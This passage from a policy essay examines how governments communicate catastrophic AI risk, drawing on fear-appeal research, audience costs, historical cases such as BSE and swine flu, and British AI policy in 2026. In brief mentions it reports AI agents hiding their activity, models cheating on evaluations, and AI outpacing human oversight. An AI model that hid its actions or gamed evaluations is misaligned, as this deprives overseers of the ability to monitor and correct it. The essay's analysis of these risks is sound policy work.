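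Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, used such cases, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, to argue that writers on disasters had focused on the public when they should have looked at elites. Officials and other powerful people may fear that the public will panic, may cause a panic, or may panic themselves. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is easier to apply after an event than to test. Their idea that elites panic fits the autumn of 2026 only loosely, because Coxon's warning alarmed Congress but its members mostly asked for committees and bills.

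Officials may have a more personal reason to avoid frightening people. Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard advise governments on how to talk about risk, and Sandman's clients often wanted the public to take precautions without being scared. Sandman and Lanard (2003) called this "fear of fear". They thought officials were right to expect criticism for frightening people, but wrong to believe that the public's fear would be permanent and unbearable. If so, an official who speaks of preventing panic may partly be avoiding blame, perhaps without realising it. Burnham may have had that criticism in mind when he said he did not mean to alarm anyone.

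### Fear and the power to act

A warning can fail without causing panic, because frightened people may do nothing. Health campaigners have studied this problem for decades through fear appeals, messages that describe a threat and recommend a way to avert it. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of many such studies in 2015 and found that fear appeals can change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, particularly under certain conditions, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*. In an earlier analysis, Witte and Allen found that one important condition is that people believe they can protect themselves. Fear appeals also seem to work better when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated.

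The usual explanation is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises. Frightened people want to stop being frightened, and they can do so by reducing either the danger or only the fear. A smoker who learns that cigarettes kill can reduce the danger if they also learn where to get help with quitting, but one who sees no way to quit can only reduce the fear, for instance by deciding that the doctor is exaggerating. The same warning can therefore persuade one person and make another more resistant.

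*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work. Critics argue that they provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in very rare cases. In one study, showing parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination strengthened their belief that vaccines cause autism. The evidence is also limited because researchers usually ask people what they intend to do rather than measuring what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that one fear made no difference to how many people had a tetanus jab.

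Campaigners can also stress what people gain by taking a precaution. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an analysis of 93 studies in which such messages were more persuasive than messages about losses when the aim was to prevent infectious disease. This is not evidence for opportunity framing, because the health messages promised the benefits of taking the precaution, while governments that talk about opportunity usually promise the benefits of the technology that might need precautions. An equivalent message about AI would describe what people gain from well-tested models.

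There is no vaccine against an AI catastrophe, and people can do nothing at home to protect themselves. If the theory is right, a bare warning that AI could kill everyone is badly designed, and many listeners will deal with their fear by deciding that the speaker is a crank. That could be one reason so many people tell pollsters they fear extinction and then do nothing about it. It would also explain why a British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he could do.

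People have to act together on AI, by voting, writing to their MPs or supporting a treaty. An official could offer the government's own action instead, as von der Leyen did when she followed her warning with plans to meet the labs and evaluate their models. This seems sensible, and it is another reason for officials who state a view to say what action will follow. But research on fear appeals is mostly about what individuals can do to protect themselves, so it doesn't show whether "we will test the models" gives a frightened person the same relief as "get vaccinated", or whether it should.

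### Experiments on AI warnings

Some critics also think warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* made this argument when they told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* sets out the argument and disputes it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how much it would matter.

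The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on worries about present harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI somewhat more capable of causing present harms. In the second, as the critics would predict, they thought those harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest. Throughout, participants rated present harms as more likely than extinction.

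The public does not seem easily distracted. But critics such as Kayser-Bril were at least as worried about politicians, and a survey of the public can't show whether politicians were distracted. A better test would be to count the hours legislatures spent on superintelligence and on present harms before and after the warnings.

The experiments also show that a warning can have only a modest effect. Five alarming items moved people's ratings by a quarter of a point when the researchers asked straight away. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies, but their article discusses only the three ratings. The article is therefore weak evidence on whether warnings create pressure for regulation.

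Other studies measure existing opinions without trying to change them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how perceived risk and trust in government and AI companies relate to support for slowing AI down or banning some of it. A survey like this can't show whether fear leads people to support regulation or whether people who already dislike AI are more inclined to fear it. It also can't predict the effect of a warning from a government people distrust.

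None of these AI studies tested a warning from an office-holder. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read newspaper-style headlines. A minister's warning might have more effect, because a minister can act on it, or less, because many people discount what politicians say. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving people the same minister's statement about AI in a vague version, a plain version or one that spells out its uncertainty. They could ask participants about trust, worry and regulation that day and again some months later. Between the two surveys, they could tell half of the participants that nothing had happened.

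## Whether a vague position keeps options open

Some officials may say little about catastrophic AI risk because they expect the evidence to improve, think a public view is hard to take back, and see little harm in waiting. This is probably the best defence of reticence. An honest official could make it, and it does not depend on the danger being small or on concerns about panic or public trust.

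Economists have a respectable version of the same idea. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that people could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and people will know more in future about what the land is worth in its natural state. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value that a simple cost-benefit comparison misses, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

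Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever choice can be undone, which counts against a minister staying silent. A minister can withdraw a warning with some embarrassment, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. The defence of silence holds only if a public statement is hard to take back and nothing worse becomes permanent while the official waits.

### Whether the evidence will improve

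Evidence about AI capabilities is in some respects already more precise than anything ministers had at the 2023 Bletchley summit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

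The full title of their post adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The clearest progress is on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

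Testers find it much harder to check what a system would do if it thought nobody was watching. Some of the best evidence so far came from the OpenAI agents that hid their activity in July, so an official who waits for more evidence of this kind is partly waiting for another incident.

### What it costs to go back on a public view

Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers for going back on a public commitment an audience cost. The idea comes from the study of international crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a "war of attrition" in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, and the damage grows as the public confrontation goes on. This makes bluffing riskier, so each side can learn from the other's escalation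 whether the other would rather fight than settle.

In Fearon's model, the risk of embarrassment from backing down helps a leader because it makes the leader's threats believable. The same could be true of AI, though defenders of reticence count that risk only as a drawback. If a prime minister publicly promised to regulate any model that passed a certain test, companies would know that breaking the promise would be embarrassing, and they might prepare for the rules.

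Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found the first direct evidence that voters impose audience costs. He told American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Audience costs appeared under a wide range of conditions and rose as the president escalated further.

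Sixteen points is a lot for a politician, but the figure doesn't show whether backing down is the worse choice. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A president who keeps the promise to fight may lose more support than one who breaks it. Similarly, a minister who had warned about AI might lose less support by dropping the subject than by passing a law that drove investment abroad.

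Reassuring the public can also commit a government to a position. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that if voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In their survey experiment, presidents lost support for either reversal but lost more for abandoning a threat, partly because of how people treated new information. If this carries over to AI, a government that reassures the public and later has to regulate would lose some support, but less than one that warns and later does nothing. That would give politicians a reason to prefer reassurance.

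Audience costs are harder to find outside surveys. Survey respondents read a few sentences focused on a broken promise, whereas voters in a real crisis usually care more about whether the policy was right than whether the leader was consistent. Leaders also seldom make threats too clear to back out of. That could mean that audience costs matter little, or that leaders fear them enough to avoid clear threats, so the rarity of punishment by voters is weaker evidence against audience costs than it seems.

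Changing position on AI seems to have done politicians little harm so far. Senator Cruz and Ted Lieu both came round to AI safety bills without obvious damage to their standing. But they moved towards caution after alarming news, which they could cite as their reason. A leader who gave a warning in 2026 and wanted to withdraw it after ten quiet years would have no such event to cite.

How much a reversal damages an official also depends heavily on what the official first said. The president in Tomz's study promised unconditionally to use force, whereas an official who says "Unlikely before 2035, and I'll look at it again next year" has promised only to review an estimate. The vaccine experiments suggest that people forgive a mistaken estimate more readily if the speaker admitted doubt, so the fear of a reversal is a better argument against stating a view confidently than against stating one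 at all.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a law on frontier AI takes 24 months from the start of drafting until it applies. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 6.7 times in that period, so AI systems would handle tasks about 100 times longer when the law applies than when drafting began. A time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of one person's full-time work.

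A delay before drafting starts adds to this. The horizon grows about tenfold each year, so if an official spends a year gathering evidence and then two years making a law, the law will apply to systems with horizons about 1,000 times longer than when the official began.

These figures assume that the trend continues, and it may not. The measured trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor would not change the multiple of 100. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter would change it to about 67 or 170. The reanalysis could not test for bias from METR's most capable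 human testers, who may have taken on the harder tasks. The AI Security Institute's slower estimate for cyber tasks, one doubling every five months, gives a multiple of about 28.

A system that can handle a task 100 times longer isn't necessarily 100 times more capable, let alone 100 times more dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose much more steadily with length. Today's models are already well past 30 minutes, so each further tenfold increase probably represents about as large a gain in capability as the last, though this is a guess for tasks much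 longer than any that people have timed.

A law that lists particular abilities or a fixed amount of computing power may be out of date before it applies. A law that lets a regulator change its tests every few months would have less of this problem. If lawmakers can't yet picture the systems they are regulating, that is a good reason to keep the rules flexible but a poor reason to start later, although someone could reasonably use the 100-fold figure to argue for waiting.

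Governments can also shorten the 24 months without a minister saying publicly how likely a catastrophe is. Officials can draft a bill without introducing it, hire people who know how to test models, agree on emergency contacts with the companies, and rehearse what to do if an agent gets loose on a hospital's network. These preparations also address much of the worry about speed, because a government with a finished bill and trained staff can wait longer before acting than one with neither.

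Officials can prepare quietly until they need other people's agreement. At that point they have to say something about the danger or let the preparation stall. Legislators have to vote for compulsory testing, and they will ask what it is for. A treasury wants reasons before it spends billions. Foreign governments are unlikely to accept inspections for a danger that the government proposing them won't describe. Hospitals and power companies need some idea of the threat before they spend their own money preparing for it.

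### Reassurance about British beef

British vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. In February 1989, a working party under Richard Southwood, a zoologist, gave a good example of stating uncertainty when it concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

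Ministers mostly repeated the reassuring half. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In December 1995 the prime minister, John Major, told the House of Commons that there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to humans. Major's statement, like Bouverot's remark about AI in 2025, described the evidence at the time, but people deciding what to cook heard it as advice.

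On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The government had millions of cattle slaughtered, and the human disease has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

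The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, found that ministers had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with avoiding an alarmist reaction. It did not accuse the government of lying, but it judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that people felt betrayed when they learned the truth.

One of the inquiry's findings casts doubt on the claim that reticence keeps options open. Britain had taken sensible precautions, including a ban in November 1989 on using the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, in human food. But many people did not believe that BSE threatened human life, and the inquiry found that this affected how rigorously they carried out the measures. A minister who was telling the country that beef was safe could not easily tell a slaughterhouse that a missed piece of spinal cord might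 kill someone.

So reassurance did not stop ministers from tightening the rules, which they did several times before 1996. But it left them unable to explain how much the rules mattered without appearing to contradict themselves. They had a standing body of experts, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, and a unit that watched for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and found the new form. Both reviewed the science, but nobody regularly checked whether the public message still matched it.

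### A promise to vaccinate everyone

The American government made a different mistake in 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu that winter, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country and gave his superiors about two weeks to decide. Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decisions from files and interviews for *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote at the request of the next administration's health secretary.

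President Gerald Ford's aides told him that he couldn't win politically. If no pandemic came, he would look wasteful and alarmist, and if one did, people would say he hadn't done enough. But one aide remembered thinking that Sencer's memo would leak if the White House rejected it, and called the memo "a gun to our head". So even before Ford had said anything publicly about swine flu, private advice had made it difficult for him to do less than the memo recommended.

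On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists and asked for a show of hands. Every hand went up, and he announced the programme on the spot. He acknowledged that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be", but asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

By July nobody anywhere had reported a case for months, and insurers were refusing to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but officials had called the probability unknown, so they had no estimate to lower. Ford continued the vaccination program. Cooper had refused to give him a number in March, though he once offered "one to 99", the same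 range that Hinton later gave for the probability of AI taking over.

Congress had resisted protecting the manufacturers from lawsuits, but it changed its mind in August after a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu was a possible cause for four days, until laboratory tests ruled it out. By then the bill was already moving through Congress, which passed it in about a week, evidently because legislators were frightened.

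Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. On 16 December the government suspended the programme while it investigated cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Mass vaccination never resumed, and no pandemic occurred.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg trace the trouble to how officials framed the choice in March. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine quickly, but nobody had to decide that spring whether to inject it into 200 million people. Sencer put both decisions in one memo with one deadline. The government could have produced the vaccine and tied the injections to a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Some sceptics in the states said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the disease had returned.

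Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to publish their assumptions before deciding, and to ask what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Ford had publicly admitted uncertainty only about whether a pandemic would come, and had not said what he would do if it looked less likely, so in July he was "stuck."

Neustadt and Fineberg give some support to reticence at the top. They thought it obvious that the president should not have fronted the 1976 swine flu programme. Sencer, the CDC director, would have preferred to take the request to Congress himself, and Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, was willing to announce the programme. A technical agency can usually revise its advice more easily than a president can. On AI, a government could let its testing institute publish a provisional estimate while the prime minister says what the government will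 do at different levels of risk.

### A treaty without controls

In the early 1980s governments negotiated over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted limits on the use of CFCs in aerosols. The European Community, which had plenty of unused production capacity, preferred a cap on capacity. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

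The convention obliged countries to cooperate on research, share information and take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, a phrase each could interpret as it liked. They were less vague about the danger, accepting that changes to the ozone layer could harm health and the environment and listing CFCs among the substances that might cause such changes. The convention also created a regular conference of its members and a procedure for adding binding protocols. An accompanying resolution asked the UN's environment programme to continue the talks on CFCs and to aim for a conference on controls in 1987.

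Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. The conference met on time, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a freeze on the main CFCs and then a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. The cause of the Antarctic loss was still in dispute when they signed. The protocol scheduled reviews at least every four years from 1990, and let members tighten existing controls without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

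The ozone negotiations are the best case for a cautious text, but the negotiators were cautious mostly about the remedy. Governments that didn't know what limits they would accept still agreed that there was something to worry about and arranged to meet again. The Seoul ministers' plan for AI risk thresholds was similar, but the ozone negotiators had a treaty and a UN agency to hold them to the date they had set.

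The ozone negotiators also had more time. The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and the damage built up gradually, so the delay did some harm but did not change the nature of the problem. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow more than 300-fold in 30 months.

### What separated the cases

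The three governments were not equally vague, but how vague they were does not explain why their outcomes differed. Ford was more open about his uncertainty than British ministers were about theirs, yet he ended up with fewer options. His promise had no conditions and no date for reconsidering it. British ministers had good scientific advice, but what they had told the public made it awkward to act on that advice with much urgency. The Vienna negotiators had promised very little and had agreed when they would next decide.

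Cooper's July meeting with Ford was a review of a sort, and Britain's advisory committee met for years, but having experts on hand was not enough. In Vienna, the governments arranged to review the policy itself and could change it. An AI minister who keeps every intervention open, as Narayan did, has made few promises that could limit him later. But he benefits from this only if someone is responsible for returning to the question and has the authority to recommend one of the interventions.

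### What three cases can prove

Three cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence. Ford's promise looks rash because the pandemic never came. If it had, historians might well call the programme foresighted and say Cooper was wise not to be distracted by the quiet summer. People remember the beefburger because the beef was dangerous. Officials have also reassured the public about many scares that came to nothing, but few reports discuss those.

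A cautious treaty with regular meetings can also achieve much less. Governments modelled the 1992 convention on climate change partly on the Vienna one. It described the danger in general terms, set up a conference of members and provided for later protocols. The members have met almost every year since 1995, yet global emissions are far higher than in 1992. A small number of manufacturers made CFCs, and they were able to sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Frontier AI also has few producers, but so far nobody has a safe substitute to sell.

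The cases show that an official can lose something by offering soothing words while waiting, as happened in Britain. The records also include people's recollections of the constraint, such as that of the aide who thought there was no way back from Sencer's memo. These recollections are better evidence than a guess based on the outcome, though Neustadt and Fineberg's interviewees already knew the outcome when they gave them.

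A fairer test would start with the warnings instead of the famous disasters. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did something similar in 2013, examining 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms, including the swine flu programme. But they were looking for unnecessary regulation, not for what officials had said beforehand. To find out whether vagueness usually keeps options open, a researcher would have to list the hazards that scientists raised in, say, 1980, record how officials spoke about each one, and only then look up what happened.

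## How official positions shaped AI policy in Britain, the United States and the European Union

A statement can come before a policy without causing it. Ministers sometimes announce an opinion to justify a decision they had already made, and sometimes the same event prompts both the opinion and the policy. Dates and comparisons with governments that said something different help to separate these cases. Since 2023, officials' statements about catastrophic AI risk seem to have affected how they acted more than whether they acted.

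### Britain: an institute without a forecast

Rishi Sunak's position on catastrophic AI risk did not create Britain's AI Safety Institute, but it probably decided what the institute was for. In April 2023 his government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Part of the taskforce's job was to give Britain its own capability in the technology and to spread its use. A month later, experts published the statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. In a speech that October, he said a complete loss of control was very unlikely but would have grave consequences, and he proposed an institute to test new models. In November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

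*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding document for the institute, argued for testing AI because governments did not understand it well enough to make good policy. It said that only governments could test for threats to national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. The government wanted to make sure that Britain and the world were not "caught off guard" in a field the document called "highly uncertain".

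That argument does not go out of date as a forecast would. Later governments could keep the institute without agreeing with Sunak about extinction, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Its founders had included both safety and security in its scope, which made it easier to rename in 2025. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was testing the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems and studying how models cheat in evaluations. By then politicians of both main parties wanted some credit for it. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a peer listed the institute among the achievements of the last Conservative government (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In November Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for "a global asset".

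A comparison with the United States suggests that the institute might have survived without any of this goodwill. The Biden administration announced an American equivalent in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and it has also survived, under a president who called the danger a hoax. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with the British institute. But according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends some sixty times as much relative to the size of its economy. Official attitudes may explain part of that gap, although Congress has never been generous to the agency that houses the American centre.

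### Britain: a law that did not arrive

Sunak had also put off legislation until people understood the technology better. An academic who disagreed told the Science Media Centre at the time that regulation was hard to get right, but that this was "all the more reason to start now".

In opposition, Labour promised in its June 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Five weeks later, with Labour in office, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". No bill followed that year. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration. In January 2026 the government told the Lords that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate", over both its definition and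 whether anyone could achieve it. In May, when an MP suggested that voluntary commitments were insufficient and asked for enforceable standards, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, began his reply with the existing rules. Westminster Brief reproduces both exchanges.

Sunak had made understanding AI a condition for regulating it but didn't say how much understanding would be enough, so any successor could go on waiting. Labour rejected that condition and promised a law, but it didn't pass one either. Since the two governments took opposite positions on legislation with the same result, the pressures they shared, growth and the relationship with Washington, are a better explanation than what either said. Breaking the promise also seems to have done Labour very little political harm. Voters can punish a broken promise only if they notice it, and in 2025 few were following the progress of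 an AI bill.

The delay left the institute relying on the companies' goodwill, which was plentiful at first. A minister told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that it had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to UK Parliament. But in September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with Burnham in the Commons. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and the American government had shown in June that the company could not always choose who used its models. Still, a regulator with legal powers could have demanded access or at least an explanation.

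### From "doomerism" to the institute's letter

On 1 October 2026 Narayan said the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". The headline of PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) is blunter. Three days earlier he had told Fortune that the risks had "only grown". A person can consistently think that a danger is growing and that colleagues talk about it too much. But an official who complains of "doomerism" is describing other people's mood and has not said how likely the bad outcome is. Using the word is also a small threat to other politicians, who can expect the same label if they speak up.

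If Narayan meant to discourage alarm in his own government, he didn't succeed for long. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) reported that in mid-September another minister, Louise Haigh, was already preparing to tell governments to heed the experts' concerns. Two months later the prime minister went much further.

Around the middle of November, the Commons committee that Liam Byrne chairs published a report on AI safety. On Friday the 27th, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the department took services offline as a precaution. On Saturday, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On Sunday, the AI Security Institute sent him a letter, and on Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question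 the prime minister.

The letter, signed by Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, is the best example so far of a British official body stating its uncertainty on this subject. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that harm could follow, "with potentially significant consequences". They said AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026) quotes more of the letter in *Burnham*.

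Their central judgement is more cautious than it first sounds, because "could" describes only a possibility, and they are highly uncertain about it. Almost nothing that happens in the next five years would show them to be wrong. These passages give no number or date, but they do describe a mechanism, AI that speeds up the building of better AI, and they are quite firm about the state of the safety techniques. A company that thought its techniques were adequate could try to refute that assessment by producing the evidence.

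De Zoete and Burnikell's most important warning for policy was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Ministers had been waiting for better evidence since 2023, and the institute they had set up to provide it was now telling them that conclusive evidence might come too late. The institute had three years of measurements and had reported a measured trend before it gave this warning. That record answers the possible objection that the same reasoning would justify acting on almost any fear.

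Burnham went a little further than the letter. After reading out its passage on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, he added that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The sentence he had just read described the extent of the process as "highly uncertain". The Straits Times attributed Burnham's phrase to the institute, but the transcript, House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that it was his own comment on the letter. A prime minister is entitled to draw his own conclusion from advice, but readers of the news report would have thought that the government's scientists had drawn it.

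### What moved the prime minister

Burnham's warning came on Monday, a day after the letter arrived, but most of what he announced was older than the letter. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. Byrne, whose question prompted the statement, thought the prime minister's principles echoed a report that Byrne's committee had published a fortnight earlier. Burnham also told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, which suggests he had not changed his mind overnight.

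When Byrne pressed him on what the laboratories thought, Burnham said the intervention had come from the institute, from other leaders, and from conversations with the labs, some of which had told him that "intervention is needed". Those conversations may have mattered as much as the letter. Politicians who warn about an industry normally face its denials, but Burnham could say that its leaders were worried too.

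Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He said the speed and nature of the attack on the pensions department "does indicate" the use of AI tools, and a minute later that "we are confirming" it, although the investigation was unfinished and nobody had established who was responsible. The attack was a case of misuse, while the institute's letter was about losing control of AI systems. Stolen or disrupted services are not evidence of whether AI can improve itself. But the attack had stopped people updating their benefit claims, which made MPs more willing to listen that afternoon and may have been why the prime minister spoke.

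The letter probably helped by giving Burnham words he could defend. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows him reading out the institute's central judgement with the words "highly uncertain" left in, and insisting that he did not want "to alarm anybody". If the danger fades, he can say that he reported what his experts believed, including their doubts. The institute remains responsible for the estimate and can revise it. This worked because the institute existed, had a reputation and was willing to put its judgement in writing. Nobody had planned that in 2023, but it is the clearest link between Sunak's position and a later decision.

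### What Britain committed itself to

Burnham set out four principles to start a discussion with other countries. The first is human control at every level, meaning that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The second is transparency, with developers open about what they know and quick to report incidents. The third is independent verification, possibly by experts who work inside the laboratories. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good, and that developers should think about how to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". If governments took that phrase literally, companies could no longer release their most capable models for anyone to download. Burnham did not say whether he meant this.

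The Prime Minister's Office announced several actions the same day. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries. At home, the government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Hackers had gained access to a government department three days before the announcement. The bill did not clearly cover departments, so ministers will add a commitment to review whether it should.

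None of these measures obliges a frontier AI company to do anything new about loss of control. The government "asked" companies to be transparent and is "offering" them independent evaluation. The bill deals with the victims of attacks and contains little that applies to the people building the models. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the labs would accept the principles. Burnham replied that his conversations with the labs had been encouraging because they wanted intervention. But a company can want government intervention in general and still object to a particular inspector.

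Burnham's official view was incomplete. He set out a mechanism and some action, and repeated the institute's hedged judgement of the likelihood, but he did not say what would make him go further. He could have said, for example, that Britain would legislate if a company refused to let the institute test a model, or if a second institute confirmed that AI was doing most of the work on its successor. The Cabinet committee may set such a condition, but its stated purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", and more departments support the growth half of that purpose.

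The plan depends on a summit of leaders in Manchester in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then. If METR's trend continues, AI will by that time be completing software tasks about ten times longer than those it completes now.

### Narayan's second bank account

On 2 December, two days after the prime minister's evidence, Narayan gave a round of radio interviews. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reported that he "suggested he is worried" about that risk. Yam News, a Taiwanese site that drew on foreign press reports, described him as "very worried", but that phrase is a translation, so Lynch's Press Association report is more reliable.

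He had sounded much calmer on 28 September, when, as Ahmed reported, he said extinction would take quite severe "logical loops". His opinion may have changed, since he had presumably read the institute's letter. He may equally have been following his prime minister, because junior ministers do not usually contradict the head of government in the same week. Or he may have held both opinions all along, just as people who think their house is unlikely to burn down still worry about it and buy insurance. The interviewer had asked about worry and the Fortune reporter about Coxon's claim. He gave them different kinds of answers, and gave neither of them a likelihood.

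Narayan also said that he kept two bank accounts and that other people might consider doing the same. Manga (2026), in *Should You open a Second Bank Account amid AI Fears?*, explains that the advice was about cyberattacks. It is sensible enough and gives frightened listeners something simple to do. But a second account only helps if a bank is frozen, not if humanity goes extinct, so a listener who heard both remarks in one interview might understandably find them comic.

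Between October and December, Narayan went from complaining of doomerism to admitting worry, and the government's commitments grew over the same weeks. This is weak evidence that the minister's views shaped policy, because the minister's statements seem to have followed it. A statutory duty on the companies would change this assessment, because it would show that the government now believes its own warning enough to risk political capital on it.

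### The United States: an order and its repeal

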